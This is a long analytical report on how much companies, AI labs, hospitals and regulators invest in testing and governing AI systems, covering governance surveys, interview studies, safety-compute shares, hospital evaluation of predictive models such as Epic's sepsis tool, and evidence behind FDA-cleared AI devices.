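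Surveys differ on the trend. CIO Dive reports that 98% of 1,250 IT leaders surveyed by OneTrust, another seller of governance software, planned larger governance budgets for their next financial year, with an average increase of 24%. If total AI spending doubled while governance budgets rose by 24%, governance's share of AI spending would fall by almost 40%. IBM's executives, by contrast, said they planned to double the ethics share between 2023 and 2026.

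Surveys differ widely even on how many companies have an AI policy. Bacudo (2026), *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind*, reports a survey of 185 people who lead change programmes, conducted by the organiser of a business conference. It found that 46% of organisations had an AI governance policy, and 27% had neither a policy nor plans for one. But the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University, put the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies at 11%, down from 24%. The two surveys probably differed in their respondents and in what counted as a policy.

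Job data could provide a check, because a company that takes assurance more seriously should employ more people to do it. The same Stanford review found that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025. However, a new job title may just rename an existing post, and many organisations give the work to people who already have another job. The IAPP reports that any employee at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, can join a team that tests AI systems for weaknesses before release. Much of that effort might not appear in a governance budget or a count of governance jobs.

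### Who is responsible and who can stop a launch

In the IAPP's 2024 survey, the privacy department had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, and IT in 17% (summarised in Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025). The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, so it naturally hears from organisations where privacy staff do this work. A McKinsey and Stanford survey of nearly 500 respondents instead found that technology, information security and compliance departments mainly ran AI governance (summarised in MUFG's *AI Weekly*, 2026).

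The kind of assurance an organisation gets depends partly on who does the work. A lawyer or privacy officer can write an impact assessment but usually needs a data scientist to measure a model's error rate. Privacy teams may also have little time to spare. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns*, the median size of a privacy team fell from eight people to five in a year.

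The people responsible for governance often do not control the money. *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, a report on a 2026 survey by the research firm Verdantix, found that central technology departments increasingly hold AI budgets. Only 4% of respondents named the chief AI officer, whose job may include governance, as the final decision-maker on major AI investments. In the IBM Institute for Business Value survey, an AI ethics board was mainly responsible for AI ethics in 19% of organisations and the board of directors in 16%. Of the executives surveyed, 53% said that the bodies governing AI ethics at their company were not effective.

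Some companies have a formal review for risky projects. According to the IAPP, Mastercard screens its AI projects and sends any that are potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair. The council and a core governance team advise on how to reduce the risk. Boston Consulting Group starts its review before a project begins and does a full impact assessment if the project goes ahead. A council of senior executives reviews every high-risk use. Both companies volunteered these descriptions, and neither includes an example of a project that the council cancelled or specifies whether the council could overrule a product team.

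In IBM's survey, only 40% of executives said their organisation had at least partly adopted a risk assessment framework with a review process for high-risk projects, and 30% said the same of impact assessments.

IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026. Three-quarters reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed "AI-driven action", according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). These delays could reflect the discovery of dangerous faults or merely slow paperwork, and the figure does not distinguish between them.

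In one example from IBM's ethics report, a financial services firm reviewed all 165 pieces of information that a credit-scoring model used to help set loan prices. For each one, the reviewers asked whether it could plausibly affect a person's ability to repay. They found no plausible reason for three and removed them. The check needed staff time and access to the model, but no new technology. It could have protected borrowers who would never have known why their loan was expensive.

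### How assurance competes with product deadlines

Surveys show little about how managers divide a budget, but interviews show more. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. The studies covered "responsible AI", which includes fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development.

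That count shows how often researchers heard the complaint, not how many companies neglect the work. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and researchers observed people at work in only three of the studies. The review excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers, so it offers little evidence about police forces or public hospitals. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind.

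Interviewees describe a fairly consistent process. The team building a product sets the timetable and the budget, and the people who test it for bias or privacy problems have to work within them. Companies also tend to assign engineers and data scientists to the main model first. When testing would cost more or delay a launch, staff who argue for it often meet resistance from their leaders.

In two of the more recent studies in the review, by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), participants described unreasonable time limits as a major obstacle. They could check a system for bias only superficially, although they knew how to do a deeper analysis and would have done one with more time. In such cases a company can truthfully say that it tested for bias, and a survey would record that it did.

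Outside expertise is also easy to cut. Participants in studies by Hine and Barnaghi (2024) and Hopkins and colleagues (2025) had tried to bring specialists in the relevant field into model evaluations. The internal responsible AI teams wanted these experts, but the attempts failed because the timetables did not match and there was not enough money to recruit them.

This suggests a form of underinvestment that the economic models leave out because they treat each company as a single decision-maker. A delay hurts the product team immediately. If testing prevents a lawsuit three years later, the whole company benefits, and the team may have moved on by then. A company could therefore test less than is in its own interest, even ignoring harm to outsiders. Senior managers can correct this by giving assurance its own budget and timetable, or by letting someone outside the product team postpone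 a launch.

Start-ups find assurance harder to prioritise. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses and start-ups recognised the importance of checking for bias, but that the pressure to survive left little room for it. This fits the Evans and Gilpatric model, in which a firm in danger of failing through poor sales cuts spending on safety. The finding is relevant to hiring tools, many of which come from small suppliers, but it is five years old and may be out of date.

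The situation has improved in some respects. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and some who found a bias did so by accident. One organisation had told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. In studies published since 2023, many participants had established testing procedures and used publicly available tools. Some of the better evidence of change comes from Vaast (2025), who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important, but this is their impression, not a measure of spending.

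Formal requirements for testing can advance faster than actual practice. Deng and colleagues discuss a few studies of finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it systematically or assigned staff with the right expertise.

A larger budget would not solve everything either, because a company can spend money on testing and learn very little. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. The same system can pass one fairness measure and fail another, so someone who tries enough of them may well find one that it passes.

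### What persuades managers to pay

According to Deng and colleagues, employees who want more money for this work use four main approaches. They can make the work cheaper, for example by fitting tests into tools that engineers already use. They can also appeal to long-term profit and reputation, to what customers want, or to the law.

Many of the people interviewed said that they used the argument from profit when trying to convince their leaders, pointing to customer trust, a stronger brand and lower legal risk. But a manager who accepts this argument has little reason to fund a test that would mainly protect rejected applicants. Hadley and colleagues (2024) describe companies that adopted ethical practices selectively, when the practices suited their business incentives. In a survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, 62% of executives reported regular tension between business goals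 and ethical values.

Managers also find it hard to see what they are getting for the money. When the IAPP asked about difficulties in reporting on AI governance, the most common answer (61%) was the lack of tangible metrics. Everyone notices a missed launch date, but the accounts don't show failures that were prevented.

Assurance work is easier to justify when a customer requests it, because the request affects sales now. Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and Schor and colleagues (2024) both found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. Large clients can have the same effect on deployers. The investment firm Fidelity told IBM's researchers that its clients increasingly demanded information about its use and governance of AI. The customer for a hiring tool, though, is the employer, who may never ask how many qualified people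 the tool wrongly rejected.

Regulation can create demand for tests that customers do not request. Practitioners often cite the risk of breaking the law to win support for their work, since this makes the work a condition of doing business. The tactic works especially well in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. It can also work before a law takes effect, and some companies began preparing early for the EU's AI Act.

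Companies may concentrate on whatever the law covers. In four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities within responsible AI, privacy always ranked first, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. Deng and colleagues connect privacy's top ranking with existing privacy laws. If this pattern holds, a law that requires bias audits will probably lead companies to do them, but may do little to improve accuracy or monitoring after release.

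A legal duty also does not guarantee careful work. Practitioners in several studies worried that, without enough time and staff, their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Some researchers want employees to have a safe way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. This would be less necessary if the people who found serious faults could reliably stop a launch. The interviews are good evidence that regulation increases budgets, but they cannot show how much safer the resulting systems are. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments.

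### How much goes to safety research

Estimates of spending on safety research are even weaker than those for company governance. The percentages people quote are often promises, recommendations or assumptions rather than measurements of actual spending. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. The pledge did not cover computing power acquired later, so even if OpenAI kept it in full, the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as the company grew. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use.

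Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites both figures and uses another, 5%, in an economic model of a lab developing AI that can outperform top human experts. The lab in the model uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Gan assumes these shares as a starting point for the calculations, so the 5% is not evidence about any real company.

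The model does show how one might decide whether 5% is too little. At these shares, the lab finishes its most advanced model in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of human control. Gan then lets the lab move computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. The lab does relatively more of the safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risks. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, or to 14% if the assumed starting chance is 25%.

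On those numbers, 5% is clearly underinvestment. But Gan acknowledges that the numbers depend on judgments about how dangerous the AI models are and how much research would help. Someone who expects little danger, or who doubts that more computing power would produce useful safety research, could use the same model to defend a much smaller share.

The lab could instead take the computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available when development ends. Gan compares the two options by how much customers lose from the extra safety research. In Gan's main scenario, customers lose less when the lab takes the computing power from capability research if they would receive less than 63.5% of the lab's computing power after development ends. Above that level,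 they lose less when the lab takes it from them.

Company filings offer a partial check. Gan reports that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses can include capability research, safety research and the company's own use of its models, so the figure is only a very high upper limit on the share spent on safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its computing power in a filing as "a single, fungible pool", which it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use.

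Better accounts would still include work that is hard to classify because it serves two purposes. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, reduces some risks and also makes the model easier to sell. If a regulator set a minimum share of spending for safety research, companies would have a reason to count as much of this work as possible toward it.

Published safety plans do not supply the missing information on assurance budgets, because a plan can commit a company to particular tests without committing it to a budget. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary. The report deliberately focuses on risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, so it leaves out bias in hiring tools.

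### Public money for research and assurance

Governments can pay for research that rivals could copy, and they can support companies that sell assurance. The UK government's £11 million fund for new assurance methods does some of both. It equals about 1% of the government's estimate of the country's assurance market in 2024.

The comparison is little help in judging whether the fund is big enough, because a cheap new test that every auditor adopts could be worth far more than £11 million. It would be more useful to know how many high-risk systems in use have been tested by an outside body, and how many of those needed correction.

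Better methods could make audits cheaper, and some employers and hospitals would then buy more of them. But an employer that loses nothing when its tool rejects good applicants has little reason to buy an audit, even at half the price.

Public money could also help buyers tell good auditors from bad ones by funding research that compares auditors' findings on systems with known faults. The results would show which methods work, and every buyer could use them. Individual audit firms have little reason to pay for this research, especially if they expect to do badly.

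## Hospital surveys on testing AI before and after use

Among organizations that deploy AI, hospitals have the best survey evidence on testing. Every year the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, sends the chief executive of each US hospital a questionnaire on information technology, to be answered by whoever there knows most about the subject. The AHA asks what share of the hospital's AI models have been evaluated, which is more informative than asking whether respondents think a budget is too small. Among nonfederal general hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024, and researchers weight the replies to represent the rest.

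The testing questions are about predictive AI, which estimates the chance of events such as a patient developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), being readmitted after discharge or missing an appointment. The scores usually appear in the patient's electronic health record. The 2023 and 2024 questionnaires did not list reading scans as a use, so the results may not apply to diagnosis from images.

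### Why the published figures differ

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed survey replies from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias.

A federal brief on the same annual survey looks much more reassuring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had tested it for accuracy, 74% had tested it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

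Most of the gap comes from hospitals that tested only some of their models. Respondents could answer "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" or "don't know". The federal headline figures include hospitals that answered "some" or "few", so a hospital that tested one model out of twenty counts. The brief also gives a stricter count of hospitals that tested all or most of their models. For 2023, this count nearly matches the figures in Nong's study, so the study probably used the stricter count too.

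| Analysis | Year | Models tested | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | Probably all or most | 61% | 44% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | All or most | 63% | 44% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | Any | 80% | 73% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | All or most | 71% | 57% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | All or most | 66% | 53% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | Any | 82% | 74% |

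The two headline figures for bias differ by 30 percentage points. Counting "any" instead of "all or most" accounts for 29 of those points, and the change from 2023 to 2024 accounts for the other one. By the "all or most" count, however, testing became more common from 2023 to 2024.

The Everson figures, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), are lower than the federal figures for the same year, probably because the paper also counts hospitals whose predictive models are not connected to the health record. These hospitals make up about a tenth of its total. If fewer than a fifth of them tested most of their models, that would explain the whole difference.

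In the same paper, 47% of hospitals using predictive models tested all or most of them for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. At another 33%, none of these three checks covered most of the models. The paper says this second group followed none of these practices, which is too harsh, because a hospital that tested only some of its models would also be in it.

Few hospitals said they tested nothing. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, which seems to leave only about 3% and 5% that answered "none". Where a hospital answered "don't know", the head office of its hospital group may have done the testing. But if the person who knows most about a hospital's technology can't say whether anyone tested a model, the hospital probably makes little use of any results.

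The question's wording also favours a high score. It covers models "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system" without specifying who did the evaluation, so a vendor's test on the hospital's data would count. If a group of 20 hospitals ran one test on its pooled records, all 20 could report it. The questionnaire did not cover what the tests found or whether the hospital changed anything as a result.

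Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) give newer figures for AI use, but no testing rates, in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, most often to write notes from recorded consultations. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept questions on AI in its latest questionnaire.

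### What a local evaluation involves

Suppose a hospital wants to test a sepsis alert before switching it on. An analyst runs the tool on the records of last year's 10,000 admissions, and suppose clinicians check the notes and find that 400 of those patients had sepsis. The tool flags 260 of them, plus 960 patients who did not have it. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 65%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis that it correctly does not flag, is 90%. Almost four in five of its alerts are false, which staff would need to know before relying on it.

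To test for bias, the analyst repeats the calculation for each group of patients and compares results such as false alarm rates. The hospital should repeat the tests periodically after launch. Retesting is harder because staff now treat the patients the tool flags, and treatment may prevent the outcome the tool predicted.

The work needs an analyst, clinicians' time, access to the tool's scores and enough patients. A small hospital can't quickly increase its number of patients. If it had 1,000 admissions and 40 sepsis cases a year, its estimate of 65% sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, compared with 5 points at the larger hospital. If a tenth of its sepsis patients belonged to an ethnic minority, it would have only four people from whom to estimate the tool's sensitivity for that group.

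The AHA's questions on predictive AI do not cover what an evaluation costs or how many staff hours it takes, so the survey can't show whether small hospitals could afford one. Much of the cost is probably fixed. If an evaluation cost $50,000 (an invented figure), an independent hospital would pay all of it, while 20 hospitals sharing one evaluation would pay $2,500 each. Sharing would save less if the hospitals' patients differed enough to need separate tests.

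### Which hospitals test

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy, 2023 | Tested for accuracy, 2024 | Tested for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Member of a group | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 63% | 74% | 60% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 55% | 53% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 60% | 72% | 55% |
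| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

These figures are from Chang and colleagues. The testing columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, and they appear to be based on the stricter count. Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with at most about 25 beds.

The gap in testing between independent hospitals and members of hospital groups grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year, because testing increased only among group members. Hospitals with high operating margins (the share of income left after running costs) were also more likely to test on local data, according to Healthcare Dive's report on Nong's study, as were hospitals that had built their own models.

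Independent hospitals use predictive AI much less than group members do, so their patients are not necessarily more exposed to untested models. Multiplying the rates suggests that about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of group members used predictive AI without reporting accuracy tests on most of it. For bias, the figures are about 26% and 33%. A poorer hospital may avoid badly tested tools because it hasn't bought any, but it also misses the benefits of good ones.

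For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, which seems to contradict the idea that the profit motive discourages assurance. But the result is hard to trust because their rates of testing for accuracy and bias were identical in both years. A few large chains could have given the same answers for all their hospitals, in which case the sample of 222 for-profit hospitals might represent only a handful of separate decisions.

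### Money, incentives or reliance on the vendor

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that some hospitals may not test because of the cost, or because they lack technical skills or financial incentives, underestimate the possible harm, or believe nobody requires testing. The evidence supports more than one of these explanations.

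Lack of money could explain why hospitals with lower margins test less, but the main advantage of high-margin hospitals may be their data teams. After adjusting for size and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found in the 2025 data that the fifth of hospitals with the highest margins were 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to have built their own predictive models. Hospitals that belonged to groups were 43 points more likely to have done so than independent ones. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who could test one.

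Lack of money is a weaker explanation for why hospitals test for bias less often than for accuracy. Once an analyst has matched predictions with outcomes, breaking the results down by sex or race should cost little more. Small hospitals may have too few patients for this breakdown, but the gap is similar among hospitals with 400 or more beds, of which 74% test most of their models for accuracy and 61% test most for bias. Weak incentives or a belief that bias testing is optional seem more likely reasons at these larger hospitals.

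Incentives may also explain which tools hospitals test. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. Staff will probably notice if a patient on the ward develops sepsis without an alert, but they are less likely to notice if a model wrongly leaves an outpatient off the list for a follow-up call. A shortage of staff could also explain this pattern, because a hospital with time for only a few tests could reasonably start with inpatients.

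Many hospitals may also assume that the vendor has done the testing. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their health record software. Everson and colleagues found that, among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year, those with predictive models from their record supplier were 22 percentage points more likely to be using it already. Those that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 points less likely to be using it than those that did only one. Hospitals that check more may wait longer to adopt, and this delay is one drawback of assurance.

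Buying from a large supplier doesn't seem to stop hospitals from testing their AI models. Among hospitals using the leading supplier of electronic health records, 80% tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals using other suppliers. The leading supplier may make testing easier, or its customers may have more staff to do it.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A funder could randomly choose two groups of independent hospitals, pay for analysts at the first, and require the second only to publish whatever testing it does. If testing rose mainly in the first group, lack of money was the main obstacle. If it rose as much in the second, hospitals could already afford to test but lacked a reason to. To study reliance on vendors, researchers could check whether the same hospital tests the models it builds but not those it buys. The AHA survey can't show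 this because its questions cover all of a hospital's models together.

Even then, a low rate of testing would not prove underinvestment, because the vendor may already have tested the tool on similar patients. Nong worries that rural and poorer hospitals buy tools designed for patients who may be very different from their own. To judge that risk, a hospital has to know which patients the developer used.

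### The federal disclosure rule

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health record software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply with it. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the disclosure has 31 items, including who paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks and how the developer validated it. The rule also requires developers to manage the tools' risks, but it does not require hospitals to test the tools themselves.

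In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule known as HTI-5 that removes both requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from Congress's audit office. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes ONC's original proposal to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. ONC eventually dropped only 14, but it still removed these two requirements as planned.

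According to Nonalgorithmic, a blog critical of the change, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The blog objects that many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review.

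A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers of the disclosures were the hospital staff who choose and approve tools, not bedside clinicians. This is a good objection, because a disclosure can prevent a bad purchase even if no doctor reads it. Some hospitals did use the disclosures this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide, lists them among the documents a hospital should require before accepting a clinical AI tool. It also says the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the same format for models they built themselves.

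*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. That total covers all the rule's changes, so the cost of the disclosures can't be determined from it. Weighing that cost against the benefit would also require knowing how often a disclosure led a hospital to reject a tool or test it more carefully.

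Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but an independent hospital with 20 beds has little bargaining power and may have nobody to read the answers. The change is therefore likely to matter most to the hospitals that do the least testing. Everson and colleagues, two of whom worked for ONC, had argued in December 2025 that hospitals' limited testing made it more important for developers to ensure their AI was safe and effective.

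Accreditors can also press hospitals to test their AI. HIT Consultant reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, with standards that include monitoring and validation. The certification is voluntary, so the first hospitals to apply may well be those that already test.

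## Independent tests of tools for diagnosis and hiring

Surveys show how many hospitals test their AI, but not what the tests find. Outside researchers have published results for a few products already in use, which can reveal faults that the developer and its customers missed or ignored. These results can't show how common such faults are, because the products aren't a random sample. Researchers tend to study products that are widely used, that they suspect of failing, or that they can get data on. Testing suspect products makes failure look too common, though it may look too rare when researchers rely on developers for data, because a developer that expects bad results can refuse.

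A fault suggests underinvestment only if a feasible test would have caught it and would have cost little compared with the harm. Judging this requires knowing who had the data and how long the test would have taken.

### The Epic sepsis model

About 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' electronic health record software, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic built a model to predict sepsis, using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before researchers at the University of Michigan published a large outside test in June 2021.

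The researchers studied 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's own medical centre, from December 2018 to October 2019. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, when a warning would have come too late to help.

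Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

They also examined alerts at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The alerts identified 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

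Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company argued that such a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, because the AUC covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases.

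Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. If checking a flagged patient takes ten minutes (an invented figure), finding each of the 183 would take about six hours of staff time. That could well be worthwhile for a deadly disease, but less so if the false alarms led staff to ignore the true ones.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion.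 University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later study, the model did no better than a coin toss when limited to data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

The model may still have worked well at some hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

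Ordinary local evaluation could have found the problem at Michigan much earlier. The test used scores the model had already produced and records the hospital already held, and it needed far fewer patients than it included. By a standard formula, 100 sepsis cases would have been enough to place the AUC between about 0.57 and 0.69, clearly below Epic's range. Michigan had that many cases in about two weeks. A small hospital with 40 cases a year would have needed a full year to get a rougher estimate, between about 0.54 and 0.72.

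But the result depended on the quality of the test. A hospital that copied Epic's billing-code definition, or counted scores from after treatment began, might have obtained a much more favorable figure.

The 2021 study did not measure how many patients the model's errors harmed, and clinicians could still recognise sepsis without the model. But the wasted work alone might have justified a test. About 6,100 of the flagged stays did not involve sepsis, and checking them at ten minutes each would have taken about 1,000 hours in less than a year. A competent analyst could probably have evaluated the model in far less time.

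### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Each hospital can adjust this version to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time, Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were consistent with the outside results.

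| Health system | AUC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. If these patients counted as missed, the model at Michigan would catch about 42% of cases instead of 60%. But no model could have given much warning for patients who were already so ill on arrival.

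A developer's central test is not enough, as the alert scores show. Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and would have caught fewer at MetroHealth's setting of 35.

All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Outside criticism seems to have contributed to a better product, since the new version addressed earlier concerns about the method. By August 2025, four years after the criticism, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

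### Evidence behind cleared medical devices

Unlike many prediction tools in health records, software that reads scans usually goes through FDA review. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Radiology accounted for 78% of them. The researchers linked 34 devices to registered trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for such outcomes.

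The paper's title overstates its evidence. The researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that the developer didn't list there. A looser standard gives a very different result. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, or 56%. Such a study doesn't have to be a registered trial, and it can measure accuracy without showing that patients do better.

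The FDA's rules help explain the shortage of trials. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective trial, which follows new patients. If the evidence for the older product was weak, the evidence for the new one can be weak too. The FDA has a separate route for new kinds of device and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness for those in its highest risk class. After clearance, manufacturers have to report certain problems.

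Abulibdeh and colleagues also blame financial incentives. Investors in start-ups reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help patients. A trial is expensive, and the developer may have replaced the software by the time it ends. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to stop testing once they have enough evidence for clearance.

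Some devices may not need a large trial. The paper proposes tests on past data before clearance, studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later trials of at least 2,000 patients that measure health outcomes. Requiring the later trials for all 1,357 devices would take about 2.7 million participants. For software that only sharpens an image, such a trial could cost more than the harm it prevented. The case for the cheaper tests on past data is much stronger, particularly if they cover different hospitals and groups of patients.

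### Whether untested devices fail more often

If a lack of clinical validation lets faults through, devices without it should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled by November 2024. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Better testing before sale could more plausibly have prevented these early failures than later ones.

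Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw figures, but a weaker one after adjustment.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software and hardware together | 239 | 12.1% |

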